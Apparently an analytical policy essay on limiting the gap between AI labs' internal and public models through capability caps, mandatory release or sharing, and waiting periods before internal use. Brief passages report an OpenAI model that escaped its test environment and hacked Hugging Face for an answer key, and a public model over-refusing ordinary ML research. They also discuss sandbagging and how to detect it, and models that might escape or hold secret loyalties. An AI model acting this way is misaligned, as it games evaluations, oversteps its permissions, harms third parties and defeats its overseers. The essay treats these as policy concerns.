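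Results also depend on how the tester runs the model. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level code. The code ran 190 times faster when the model used the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427 times faster when it used an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the result from below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark.

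The inference budget, the computing power a model may use on each answer, has a similar effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and the Pro version, which uses more computing power per answer, scores 3 points higher in Epoch AI's data, a difference that alone would exhaust a 3-point cap.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends consistent prompting and several test runs with varied prompts when developers compare a new model with an old one. Testing both models under identical conditions is fair to both, but it misses part of the gap if staff have better tools and larger budgets than any customer can get. To measure the advantage staff have, a regulator would test the internal model with the staff's tools and budget and the public model with what customers can buy. That would be closer to the purpose of a cap, but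 the result would depend on the developer's prices and internal software as well as on the models.

A cap would also give developers a reason to distort the scores. They could tune public models to the benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges makes models look more capable than they are. They could also train an internal model to do badly when tested, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators could probably detect sandbagging. It suggests giving the model extra training on AI R&D tasks, which should bring out hidden skills, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. It also recommends including private benchmarks, which are harder to prepare for.

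The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty makes it count twice. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, and its version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. A law could fix the list to prevent manipulation, but every leading model would soon pass all the benchmarks on it. Some organization would have to keep adding harder ones, and developers would have a stake in each addition.

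### A general index or one for AI R&D

Even a perfectly measured general score could miss the capability that matters most for a cap. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general factor explains about half of the variation in the benchmark scores behind the ECI. A second, weaker factor separates models that are good at long tasks with tools from models that are good at vision and advanced maths. Two models with the same ECI score can therefore differ noticeably in how useful they are for research.

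A developer could exploit this by training a model only to write and test AI code. That model might get a low ECI score despite being excellent at its job, because the index can underrate specialised models, as Epoch AI admits. The developer could then use the specialist internally, sell a good general-purpose model, and show no gap by this measure.

A focused index would close that route, and it would not penalise a company whose internal model is better only at interpreting video. Epoch AI already computes separate indices for software engineering and maths, and it combined about fifteen benchmarks to judge whether Mythos Preview was a big jump in cybersecurity. An index for AI R&D could use the same method, and the AI Futures Project proposes something similar.

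Suitable tests are hard to find. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's recent models did so well on its automated AI research tasks that the results no longer showed whether a model was below the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview was nowhere near able to replace its senior researchers, but it based that judgement on daily use of the model and admitted that its reasons were hard to explain to others. An AI R&D index built from tasks that a computer can grade would have missed the difference between doing well on those tasks and being able to replace a senior researcher.

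Harder private tests look more promising. The Mythos system card describes an outside test in which Mythos tried to rediscover the main insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four out of five, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when staff began using Mythos, found two. A cap requires this kind of comparison. But the test was a single task with a clear goal and quick feedback, and much real research has neither.

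Research output is hard to use as a direct measure of the gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That figure reflects the company's tools, habits and hiring as well as its models, and there is no matching figure for the public model. Output also doesn't translate directly into progress. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their productivity about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated from this that overall progress was less than twice as fast.

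The cap should probably apply to both the general index and the focused one, so that a developer is in breach if the gap on either is too large. The general index draws on more benchmarks, so it is better measured and harder to manipulate. The focused index covers companies that specialise, for which the general index fails.

### Many small steps

A rule that applies to a "significantly more capable" model, as Amodei's waiting period does, has to state what the model is more capable than. Suppose the rule applies to any model more than 3 points better, and a developer whose public model scores 100 points gives its staff a new checkpoint every few weeks, each 1 point better than the last.

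| Model | Score | Lead over the previous checkpoint | Lead over the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 103 | 1 | 3 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 104 | 1 | 4 |
| Checkpoint 12 | 112 | 1 | 12 |

The rule never applies if the regulator compares each checkpoint only with the one before, even though after twelve steps the internal model is 12 points ahead of the public one. Comparing each checkpoint with the public model instead would trigger the rule at the fourth. The developer may not be trying to evade the rule, since frequent small updates are a normal way to improve a model. A single step would also be too small to measure, because the uncertainty intervals around today's scores are several points wide, but the total gain would eventually be large enough to detect.

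Existing rules have a similar weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and European rules as of 2025 and identifies three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight. One is point-in-time compliance, which is a gap because a developer may assess a system on one date and then keep changing it.

A rule could instead compare each checkpoint with the last one cleared as safe to use. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers judge a new model's risk by comparing it with one they have already evaluated. A rule like this would also add up small steps, and it would force a new review after every 3 points of progress. But it would not limit the developer's lead over the public. If reviewers clear a 103-point model, then a 106-point one and then a 109-point one, each is within 3 points of its predecessor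 while customers still have the 100-point model. A cleared model is a good reference point for a rule about reviews or waiting periods, but a cap on the internal-public gap has to use a released one.

The rule must also specify whose releases count. In Epoch AI's September data, Google's best public model scored 157.1 and the best from any company, Anthropic's, scored 162.5. If Google's staff were using a model that scored 161, they would be almost 4 points ahead of Google's customers but behind Anthropic's. Judging each developer by its own releases would penalise a company that trails its rivals, even if its staff had nothing more capable than what the public could already use. A company that has never released a model would also have no public score to compare against. Using the best public model from any developer solves both problems, but it lets the leading company benefit from a rival's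 release while keeping its own models private.

### Models that are never finished

Some rules measure time from the end of training, but a developer could keep training one model indefinitely and let staff use the newest checkpoint. A waiting period that began at the end of training would then never start, and a carelessly drafted rule might not cover any of the staff's use. This would be only a modest extension of what companies already do, since Anthropic's staff used several earlier versions of Mythos Preview before the final one.

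The two formulas at the start of this section still work, because they depend on what staff are using, finished or not. If the regulator counts every checkpoint in real use as a model, I(t) becomes a smoother curve. For an age rule or a waiting period, the regulator can likewise start a separate clock for each checkpoint on the day the developer saves it.

Scoring all those checkpoints would be expensive, and a low score may be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmark results for an early-stage model can be uninformative before fine-tuning, the later training that makes it usable. It also describes a cheaper signal that developers can track throughout training: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A regulator could use a large improvement in perplexity to decide when to run the full set of tests. It would also need to test again after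 further fine-tuning or a better scaffold, since either can make an old checkpoint much more capable.

### Public models with safeguards

Safeguards complicate the measurement of publicly deployed capabilities, P(t). In a safety assessment, a refusal can hide an ability the model has, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects inability or refusal. A regulator enforcing a cap also wants to measure the refusals themselves, because customers can't use an ability when the model refuses to answer.

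Fable 5 shows how much this choice can matter. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one user said the model blocked anything that involved pretraining, even on toy models. Another had used it to study the workings of several small models, over about two million tokens, without any trouble. A METR researcher wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would seriously weaken the group's ability to measure AI R&D. A regulator that tested the public model with its safeguards on could have the same difficulty, and might mistake blocked requests for a lack of skill.

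Testing the underlying model would let a company comply with a product that refuses most research work, but testing the product as sold would penalise the company for refusing to help build weapons. One compromise is to test the product as sold but exclude a published list of dangerous subjects. Biological weapons would be easy to put on that list. AI R&D would be harder to justify because it is the main reason for wanting a cap, yet Patel's proposal would let the public version refuse frontier machine-learning research. One user reported that when they asked Fable about an argument in a paper on self-improving AI, it immediately passed the request back to an Opus model. When that happens, the customer is using a weaker model than the company's staff, even if Fable itself is as capable as anything the staff use.

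## Rules that require release or sharing

Proposals for release rules differ on which outsiders should get a developer's internal models and whether they must get them before the company's researchers or at the same time.

### Release before AI R&D

The strictest version, in a footnote to *Beware delaying public deployment*, would require developers to release any model that can fully or almost fully automate AI R&D to the public before using it for that work internally. The rule implies a procedure, but the essay doesn't set one out.

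The developer would first have to test whether a new model is that capable. The most informative test is to give the model research to do, which is very close to what the rule forbids. A regulator would probably have to allow trial projects as long as the developer keeps the results out of its next model. If a model falls short of the threshold, the developer can give it to its research staff immediately. Mythos Preview would probably have fallen short, since Anthropic judged it nowhere near able to replace senior researchers.

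If the model reaches the threshold, the research staff keep working with older models while their colleagues build safeguards and prepare the launch. Other departments can use the new model in the meantime, because the rule covers only AI R&D. The company's researchers can start using it on launch day, at the same time as the public. Any later checkpoint that is clearly better has to go through the same steps. Otherwise, the company could release a weak early version and do its research with a strong later one.

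The developer mainly loses its head start, and how much it loses depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the launch takes 42 days to prepare, as long as Anthropic needed to get Mythos Preview to its first partners. If the old model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast and the new one would make them twice as fast, the developer loses 42 × (2 − 1.5) = 21 days of unaided research by waiting. In the AI Futures Project's forecast for February 2029, where a three-month lag separates an 84-fold uplift from a 9-fold one, it would lose 42 × (84 − 9) = 3,150 days, or more than eight years. The forecast is speculative, but the rule targets models of roughly that kind. A company subject to the rule would be under heavy pressure to cut its preparations short, including safety testing.

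Exemptions could relieve some of that pressure. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its nine-month rule. It would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

The rule has a commercial advantage for a company that can release its model. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Willison (2026) quotes in a post of 26 June, points out that developers earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Releasing early makes the most of those months. Ball was objecting to government limits on release, but his point also shows that this rule would badly hurt a company that can't release a model, since it would lose both the sales and the research.

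Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, suggested a different arrangement in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes in a post of 10 June. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argues that, by definition, the frontier then doesn't advance. That holds only until another laboratory uses the top model to build a better one. The second laboratory then has to stop using its model for frontier work, the first may start again, and the two can keep overtaking each other. The frontier would still move, but no company could use its best model to extend its own lead. Howard objected that Anthropic used its top model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, but he doesn't want to slow self-improving AI.

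A much weaker rule would leave the full model private. *Position* (2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model must also publish an "analog", a small model distilled from the large one and trained with the same data and objectives. Outside researchers could study the analog and apply what they learn to the original. The requirement applies only when the company releases the large model, so it would not cover models that stay internal. If it applied from internal deployment, outsiders would learn something about unreleased models, but only by studying a weak substitute.

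### Sharing models with rival laboratories

A public release doesn't always reach a developer's rivals. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Internal model transparency, a proposal from 2026, would require this kind of access: once a laboratory deployed a model internally, it would have to serve that model to researchers at other laboratories. The public would get no direct access. Its author calls it a rough idea and hopes mainly to weaken the incentive to automate AI R&D.

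The argument starts from the premise that companies race to automate AI research because a model that is good at AI R&D helps improve everything else they make. For example, a laboratory with a mediocre science model can build an excellent coding model, use it to develop a better science model, and beat a rival that has always specialised in science. A company that declines to automate its research can therefore expect to lose in every field, however worried it is about the risks.

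Sharing takes that advantage away, because the rival's researchers get the coding model on the same day without paying for it. The rival can spend the money it saved on things it doesn't have to share, such as scientific training data, and may end up with the better science model. Each company would then prefer that another company build the next research tool. If they all cut back on building these tools for this reason, AI R&D slows down even though no regulator ordered it.

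The argument that mandatory sharing discourages development doesn't hold when sales alone cover the cost of building a model. Suppose a hypothetical research model costs 10 to build, gives its owner a lead worth 8 and earns 6 in sales. Without sharing, the company gains 8 + 6 − 10 = 4. With sharing, the lead disappears and the company loses 4, so it doesn't build the model. But if sales bring in 12, the company builds it under either rule.

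The proposal's author accepts that coding models are a huge source of revenue and that sharing removes only one reason to build them. The revenue alone may well be enough reason for developers to build them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's was growing even faster.

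A shared tool also doesn't make laboratories equal. In Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with four times its rival's R&D compute progresses about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45) when their researchers are equally productive. A better shared model speeds up both by the same factor, so the ratio of their speeds stays the same but the gap between them grows faster. The laboratory with the most compute therefore still has some reason to build a tool it must share.

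The author's most serious caveat is that the rule would probably speed up total AI progress in the short term by making lagging companies competitive again. Having more competitors would also make a slowdown harder to agree on. Lagging companies would benefit immediately, but the slowdown would come only after companies had changed their investment plans. The frontier might not move faster at first, since the leader already had its own model, but the leader would find it harder to pause with rivals close behind. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI R&D is the end of 2028. If that is about right, most of the rule's effect could be the early acceleration.

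A rule that applied only to US companies would also leave Chinese laboratories free to automate their research while the United States gave up part of its lead. The proposal's author thinks China would probably join a shared scheme, because sharing helps whoever is behind. The United States, which is ahead, might refuse to join for the same reason.

The benefit to safety testing is more dependable, because it doesn't require companies to change their investments. Rival safety teams could examine models that outsiders otherwise never see. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in search of an answer key. According to the proposal's author, OpenAI had deployed the model internally for research. If so, the rule would have given safety staff at Anthropic or Google DeepMind access to it, and they might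 have found the problem first. The rule would not have given them access while OpenAI was only testing the model.

A law would have to list the laboratories entitled to access. It would also have to limit prices, since a developer could otherwise keep rivals out by charging very high fees.

### Choosing the recipients

Sharing with outside safety researchers costs the least, and legislatures would be easiest to persuade to require sharing with governments, but neither kind of sharing limits a developer's lead over its competitors.

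| Recipient | What access achieves | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Wide awareness of what AI can do, and a broader spread of its benefits | Outsiders' inability to retrain the model or look inside it |
| Rival laboratories | A smaller research lead, and scrutiny by experts with a motive to find faults | The public's lack of access, and the industry's power over everyone else |
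| Outside safety researchers | More safety research and independent testing | The developer's lead over rivals and the public |
| Governments | Better-informed regulation and defence | The public's inability to check how the government uses the model |

*Model access for third-parties* argues for giving model access to outside researchers and other groups working to make AI go well. Its deliberately long list includes evaluators, forecasters, academics, grant-makers and people building defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. The post acknowledges that giving access to just three to five of these organisations might capture most of the value, and suggests that giving outsiders equal access might do more good than increasing their staff tenfold. One commenter expects most good safety work to happen outside the leading company when it matters most, partly because many safety researchers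 at AI companies will be working for one that has fallen behind. The commenter also thinks a developer could give access to a fifth as many outsiders as it has internal users without much extra risk.

Voluntary access is an unreliable basis for this work. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that loosen restrictions on cybersecurity work for approved outsiders, but a commenter on the post knew of no equivalent for AI R&D. Another argued that METR has good reason to keep any special access private, because other groups would then press the developers for the same if they knew. Several people objected, and one wanted evaluators to be free to complain publicly when restrictions hamper their work. A legal right to access would settle the argument, since evaluators would no longer depend on the developers' goodwill.

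The post leaves out rival laboratories because sharing with them raises harder problems and they already have their own models. It also leaves out governments because they have their own leverage over developers, though its author would worry if a government had much better access than the public. Kokotajlo similarly argues that officials with full access could supervise a company better, but the public still couldn't tell whether a president had secretly ordered the company's AIs to be loyal to him.

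*Beware delaying public deployment* favours full public access because it reveals what models can do and makes society aware of it. The essay cites *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, public models lag internal ones by months while only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI research accelerating, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. The scenario is fiction, but politicians and voters are plausibly slower to react to abilities they have only read about.

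Who gets access should depend on the rule's purpose. If the aim is better safety research, sharing with a few dozen expert groups may be enough. If the aim is to stop one company from getting far ahead of its rivals, the rule has to give those rivals access, either directly or through a public release that doesn't exclude them.

### Diffusing AI and publishing research

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) goes well beyond a release rule. Axios' *First look* (2026) says it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

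The plan's four principles are to prevent rapid AI-driven research, publish how companies develop AI, diffuse AI broadly, and keep progress reversible in case the deal collapses. Diffusion has no separate mechanism, and Kokotajlo expects it to follow from the first two principles. He told 80,000 Hours that the public should not be far behind any company or government in its access to AI or its understanding of it, and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. He would prefer AI companies to automate their own jobs last, and complains that they are automating them first.

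Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, and that everyone in the world could use the resulting AIs. Unlike a cap on the internal-public gap, a ceiling lets laggards catch up, because the leader has to stop and wait.

*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, treats diffusion (who has capable AI) and the publication of research (who knows how to make it) as separate decisions. All its options maintain public access to frontier models, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading a description or a test result. Under the recommended option, "total research transparency", almost all algorithms, code and experiments would become public immediately, but model weights would stay in secure data centres. Members of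 the public could buy computing time there and experiment on checkpoints during training. This would nearly eliminate the internal-public gap, since outsiders could work with a new checkpoint as soon as the company's own researchers could.

Publishing research has benefits that access to a finished model can't provide. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that researchers at competing companies could call out violations as they happen, and that a company would find it much harder to hide secret loyalties in its AI. Publication also does more than internal model transparency to weaken the incentive to race, because a company that shares only a model can still profit from the secret methods behind it. The transparency plan gives the example of AIs that reason in a form humans can't read. Each company now has a reason to develop them in case a rival does so first. If all research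 were public, each company would see its rivals' attempts and have to share any gains of its own.

But published methods also reach secret projects. The plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 47% if auditors filter the information that leaves the data centres and 14% if researchers must stay on site without outside communication. Its authors accept the higher figure because they fear poor regulation more than covert projects.

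A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario argued that researchers who communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, which would make rules about large data centres useless. The project conceded in reply that restricting communication would have some benefits, but warned that the public would find it harder to assess the risks. This disagreement matters less for a release rule because customers get a model's answers and not its design, although rivals can still train their own models on those answers.

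*AI 2040* also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, and it puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. A single government could adopt a release rule without such an agreement.

### When a developer cannot release

A developer may be unable to release a model because it considers the model unsafe or because a government forbids the release, as with the June 2026 export controls. A government ban can immediately put a company in breach of a cap, even if its internal use of AI doesn't change. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 became its best public model again. If staff kept using a model of Fable 5's level, the gap rose from zero to 4.8 points on Epoch AI's index, and a 3-point cap would have required them to stop. A cap that measured the gap from the best public model of any developer would have let them continue, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5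 Pro was only 0.8 points behind Fable 5.

Lawmakers could apply the cap anyway and freeze internal use. That makes sense if testers suspect the model is misaligned, since AI R&D is one of the worst jobs to give a misaligned model. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that a model posing an unacceptable risk in use may also be too dangerous to train, because it might escape or persuade people to deploy it. A freeze would not remove that danger, because the weights would still exist. It would also have to exempt safety work, or the company couldn't investigate the model well enough to fix it.

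A freeze makes less sense when a government has banned the release, because an official could then halt a company's research by forbidding the sale of its product. In comparing ways to slow AI development, the AI Futures Project argues that a limit on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, but that a government could use case-by-case judgements of risk to punish a company it dislikes. A release ban aimed at one developer, combined with a strict cap, would allow the same abuse.

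An exemption for unsafe models avoids the freeze but could remove the most powerful models from the cap. It would also give a company that wanted to keep a research model to itself an incentive to declare the model dangerous and then work slowly on the safeguards. At a minimum, someone outside the company would have to confirm the danger.

Limited release is a compromise in which staff may keep using the model if vetted outsiders can use it too. It suits cases where the danger comes from users, because the developer can choose who they are. The results in cybersecurity are encouraging. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including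 400 of high or critical severity. OpenAI has also limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to approved security partners.

Security partners do little to reduce a developer's lead in AI R&D, however. A limited release would serve the purpose of a cap only if it included evaluators, safety researchers and perhaps rival laboratories. It also can't replace public sales for long. Ball notes that the companies building data centres are counting on a nearly global market, which a hundred or so approved customers can't provide. A government ban may also cover the partners, as the June export controls did, and a rule that relied on limited release would then lead to a freeze.

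The remaining option is a time-limited waiver, which would let staff use the model while the developer builds safeguards or contests a ban. Its effect depends on its length. Anthropic took 105 days to get from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the public release of a similar model. A 60-day waiver would have run out on 25 April, so Anthropic would have had to release 45 days sooner or stop its staff from using the model. A 120-day waiver would have changed nothing. A waiver should cover only the version that staff are using when it begins. Otherwise, staff could switch to stronger checkpoints during the waiver and widen the gap.

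Routinely renewed waivers would amount to an exemption. A firm end date therefore makes sense for a model that its developer considers unsafe, because the company can use the time to improve its safeguards. A developer can't end a government ban this way. The June controls lasted 19 days, so a 30-day waiver would have outlasted them, but under a longer ban Anthropic would have had to stop using the model for research through no fault of its own. A law could address this by requiring the government to justify a ban before the waiver expires, and by extending the waiver if the government fails to do so.

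## Rules that delay internal use

Unlike a release rule, an internal-use rule works even for a model that the developer can't release, because it limits what the company's own staff may do with the model and doesn't set a release date.

Five versions of such a rule appeared between August and November 2026. In an August post, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies do AI R&D only with models at least nine months old, and in a footnote it offered a fixed ceiling on capability as an alternative. In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a shorter wait that would cover nearly all internal use. Amodei then published his proposal for a law, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as a trial.

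| Rule | What it forbids | When the clock starts | Which models it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month minimum age | Using the model to do or assist AI R&D | End of training | All |
| Fixed ceiling | Using the model to do or assist AI R&D | No clock | Any model above the ceiling |
| 10 days of testing, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | The day the developer files the checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor | Model families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait |
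| Proposed law, 60 to 90 days at first | Using the model to make future frontier models more capable | End of training, on the usual reading | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Anthropic's trial, 14 days | Research aimed at making future models more capable | End of training | Each model that advances the frontier |

The age limit is the simplest of these rules, since a regulator needs only a date. But it would forbid using a cheap new model that is no better than an old one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 post by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, avoids this by letting a company use either models that are X months old or newer ones that are no more capable than those it trained X months ago. This definition requires somebody to measure capability.

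The same post calls a fixed ceiling a "freeze". Unlike an age limit, which relaxes as models get older, a ceiling stays the same until somebody raises it. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit that could rise over time. It thinks a permanent ceiling would be feasible for one country acting alone only if the ceiling was fairly high, presumably because it would not bind foreign rivals.

annawang's rule forbids the most. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the company can't test one checkpoint and then deploy another. Until the wait is over, staff may test the checkpoint for safety and continue training it, but may not put it to work. annawang considered blocking further training as well. That would have given developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints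 for testing, and better training methods would have piled up during the pause, ready to produce a sudden jump afterwards.

The rule covers a whole model family as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements count cumulatively. A developer that wrongly claims its model is exempt is penalized. A minimum capability level excludes harmless models from the rule. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early for one purpose, such as countering a model that is already causing damage.

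Amodei's proposal is less detailed. In his paragraph on the wait, he doesn't say when it starts, though Gould and Bostock take it to start at the end of training, as it does in Anthropic's trial. Under the proposal, a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, staff in the trial may use the new model for safety and security work from the start, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

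### When the public gets the model first

If the wait is long enough, the public can have a model before its developer may use it for AI R&D, which reverses the usual order. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and considers it an advantage of the nine-month rule, because society can respond to a new model before that model speeds up research.

Whether the gap becomes negative depends on when the developer releases the model. Let R be the number of days from the end of training to public release, and L the length of the wait. For AI R&D,

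gap = R − L

and the gap is negative only if R is smaller than L. Mythos Preview makes a good test. Suppose its training ended on 24 February, when staff first used it, and count the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June as its public release, so that R is 105 days.

| Length of wait | Research use could begin | Gap for AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 March | Staff lead by 91 days |
| 60 days | 25 April | Staff lead by 45 days |
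| 90 days | 25 May | Staff lead by 15 days |
| Nine months | 24 November | Public leads by 168 days |

Even the longest wait that Amodei suggests as a starting point would have given Anthropic's researchers a two-week lead over its customers. That gap is worse now because the company has paused general releases of new frontier models with no end date. Under the 14-day trial, its researchers can start using such a model after two weeks, while the public may wait indefinitely.

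Two proposals would remove this dependence on the release date. Patel's amendment starts the waiting period at public release, so a developer that delays the release also delays its own research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would drop the waiting period and let companies use only publicly released models for internal R&D. Using a chart in METR's report, he calculates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's own version of the ECI between late February and late September. His rule would have eliminated that lead for research, though he doesn't think it would slow AI development enough by itself.

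A government could instead delay access for everyone, inside and outside the developer. elifland and romeo call this a "uniform" lag, to distinguish it from an internal-only lag. Under a uniform 90-day lag, staff and customers could both start using the model on day 90 at the earliest. This would slow the developer's research as much as a 90-day internal-only lag, since its researchers would be using equally old models.

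A uniform lag, which delays internal and public use equally, postpones misuse and stops rivals from training models on the new one's outputs during the wait. But it keeps the public from finding out what the model can do, and it can at best reduce the gap between internal and public capabilities to zero. *Beware delaying public deployment* mainly objects to delaying release while the developer carries on internally, so that objection doesn't apply to a uniform lag.

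The effect of an internal-only lag depends on which developers it covers. The nine-month rule forbids AI R&D with any recent model, so an American developer could not avoid it by buying access to a rival's model. Anthropic's trial applies only to Anthropic. If the company released a model on the day it finished training, OpenAI's researchers could legally build things with it, subject to Anthropic's terms of use, two weeks before Anthropic's own capability researchers could.

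### How a lag slows research

The effect of a lag on research is easiest to see in a simple equation. Let C(t) be the capability of the newest model at time t, measured in months of unaided progress. A model with C = 12 is as far ahead of today's best as human researchers could get in a year without AI. Let u(C) be the uplift, the factor by which a model of capability C speeds up research. If staff always use the newest model, capability grows at the rate

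dC/dt = u(C(t)).

If they have to use models that are L months old, it grows at the rate

dC/dt = u(C(t − L)).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose today's model doubles the speed of research and uplift doubles again with every 24 months' worth of progress, so u(C) = 2 × 2^(C/24). Suppose also that L is three months and staff begin with today's model.

For the first three months they have nothing newer, so research runs at twice the unaided speed and C reaches 6. In months 3 to 6, they use the models the company built in months 0 to 3. The speed rises from 2 to 2.4, and C reaches 12.6, compared with 14.7 without a lag. In months 6 to 9, they use the models from months 3 to 6, and the speed rises to 2.9. The table continues the calculation and adds a nine-month lag and a ceiling fixed at the level of today's model.

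| Month | Speed with no rule | Speed with a three-month lag | Speed with a nine-month lag | Speed with a ceiling at today's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 6 | 3.1x | 2.4x | 2x | 2x |
| 12 | 6.5x | 3.6x | 2.4x | 2x |
| 15 | 15x | 4.8x | 2.8x | 2x |
| 18 | No finite value | 6.8x | 3.4x | 2x |
| 24 | No finite value | 24x | 5.1x | 2x |
| 30 | No finite value | More than 5,000x | 9.2x | 2x |

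A fixed lag slows research more as research gets faster, because more progress happens during the lag. When research runs at twice the unaided speed, a three-month lag puts the models that staff may use 6 months' worth of unaided progress behind the newest one. Research is then 16% slower than it would be with the newest model. At eight times the unaided speed, the gap is 24 months' worth, which is enough to double the uplift, so research runs at half the speed it could. At sixteen times, it runs at a quarter of the speed it could.

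The delays accumulate and eventually exceed the lag. Without a rule, C reaches 41 in month 12 and 70 in month 15. With the three-month lag, it reaches 41 about 2.7 months later and 70 about 4.4 months later.

With no rule, the equation gives an infinite speed shortly after month 17. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. A lag makes this impossible because the speed during any three-month period depends only on models from the period before. If those models had finite capability, the speed is finite, so capability is still finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to each later period.

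This is weaker protection than it sounds. With a three-month lag, the company in the example still reaches a speed of 5,000 in two and a half years. A law isn't needed to keep the speed finite, because any delay in the loop does that, and training a model already takes time. A legal wait lengthens the existing delay. The equation also leaves out limits on computing power, which would slow the later stages in every column except perhaps the last.

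A fixed ceiling is the only one of these rules that holds research speed constant. A ceiling at today's level would keep research at twice the unaided speed for as long as the rule lasted. A ceiling at the level of a model with eightfold uplift would have no effect until month 13, and research would then stay at eight times the unaided speed. In either case, the company could keep building and selling models above the ceiling, as long as those models did no research.

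### Projected delays

For more realistic estimates, Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock used the latest version of the forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines their results.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
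|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. The two analyses roughly agree, but they rely on the same model, so neither independently confirms the other.

The pattern matches the simple equation. In the model, a wait of two to three months has delayed progress by about two months by the time AI research is fully automated, and by a further one and a half to three months by the time AI can do nearly all office work. Most people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development should therefore not mind the rule, since they would expect it to delay progress only a little. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its nine-month version.

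The delays have a modest effect because, as Gould and Bostock point out, the model staff keep using during the wait is only slightly behind the new one. Staff lose the extra speed the new model would have given them, but only until the wait ends.

Lifland projects that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate. The delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait, but Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during it and use them in the run when it starts. The 14-day wait is repeated for every new model and slows the research itself.

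All these projections assume that the wait covers small improvements. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might exempt many checkpoints and lose less time than the table suggests. The trial's wording, "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", seems broader, but Anthropic decides what counts as an advance.

### Lags compared with limits on compute

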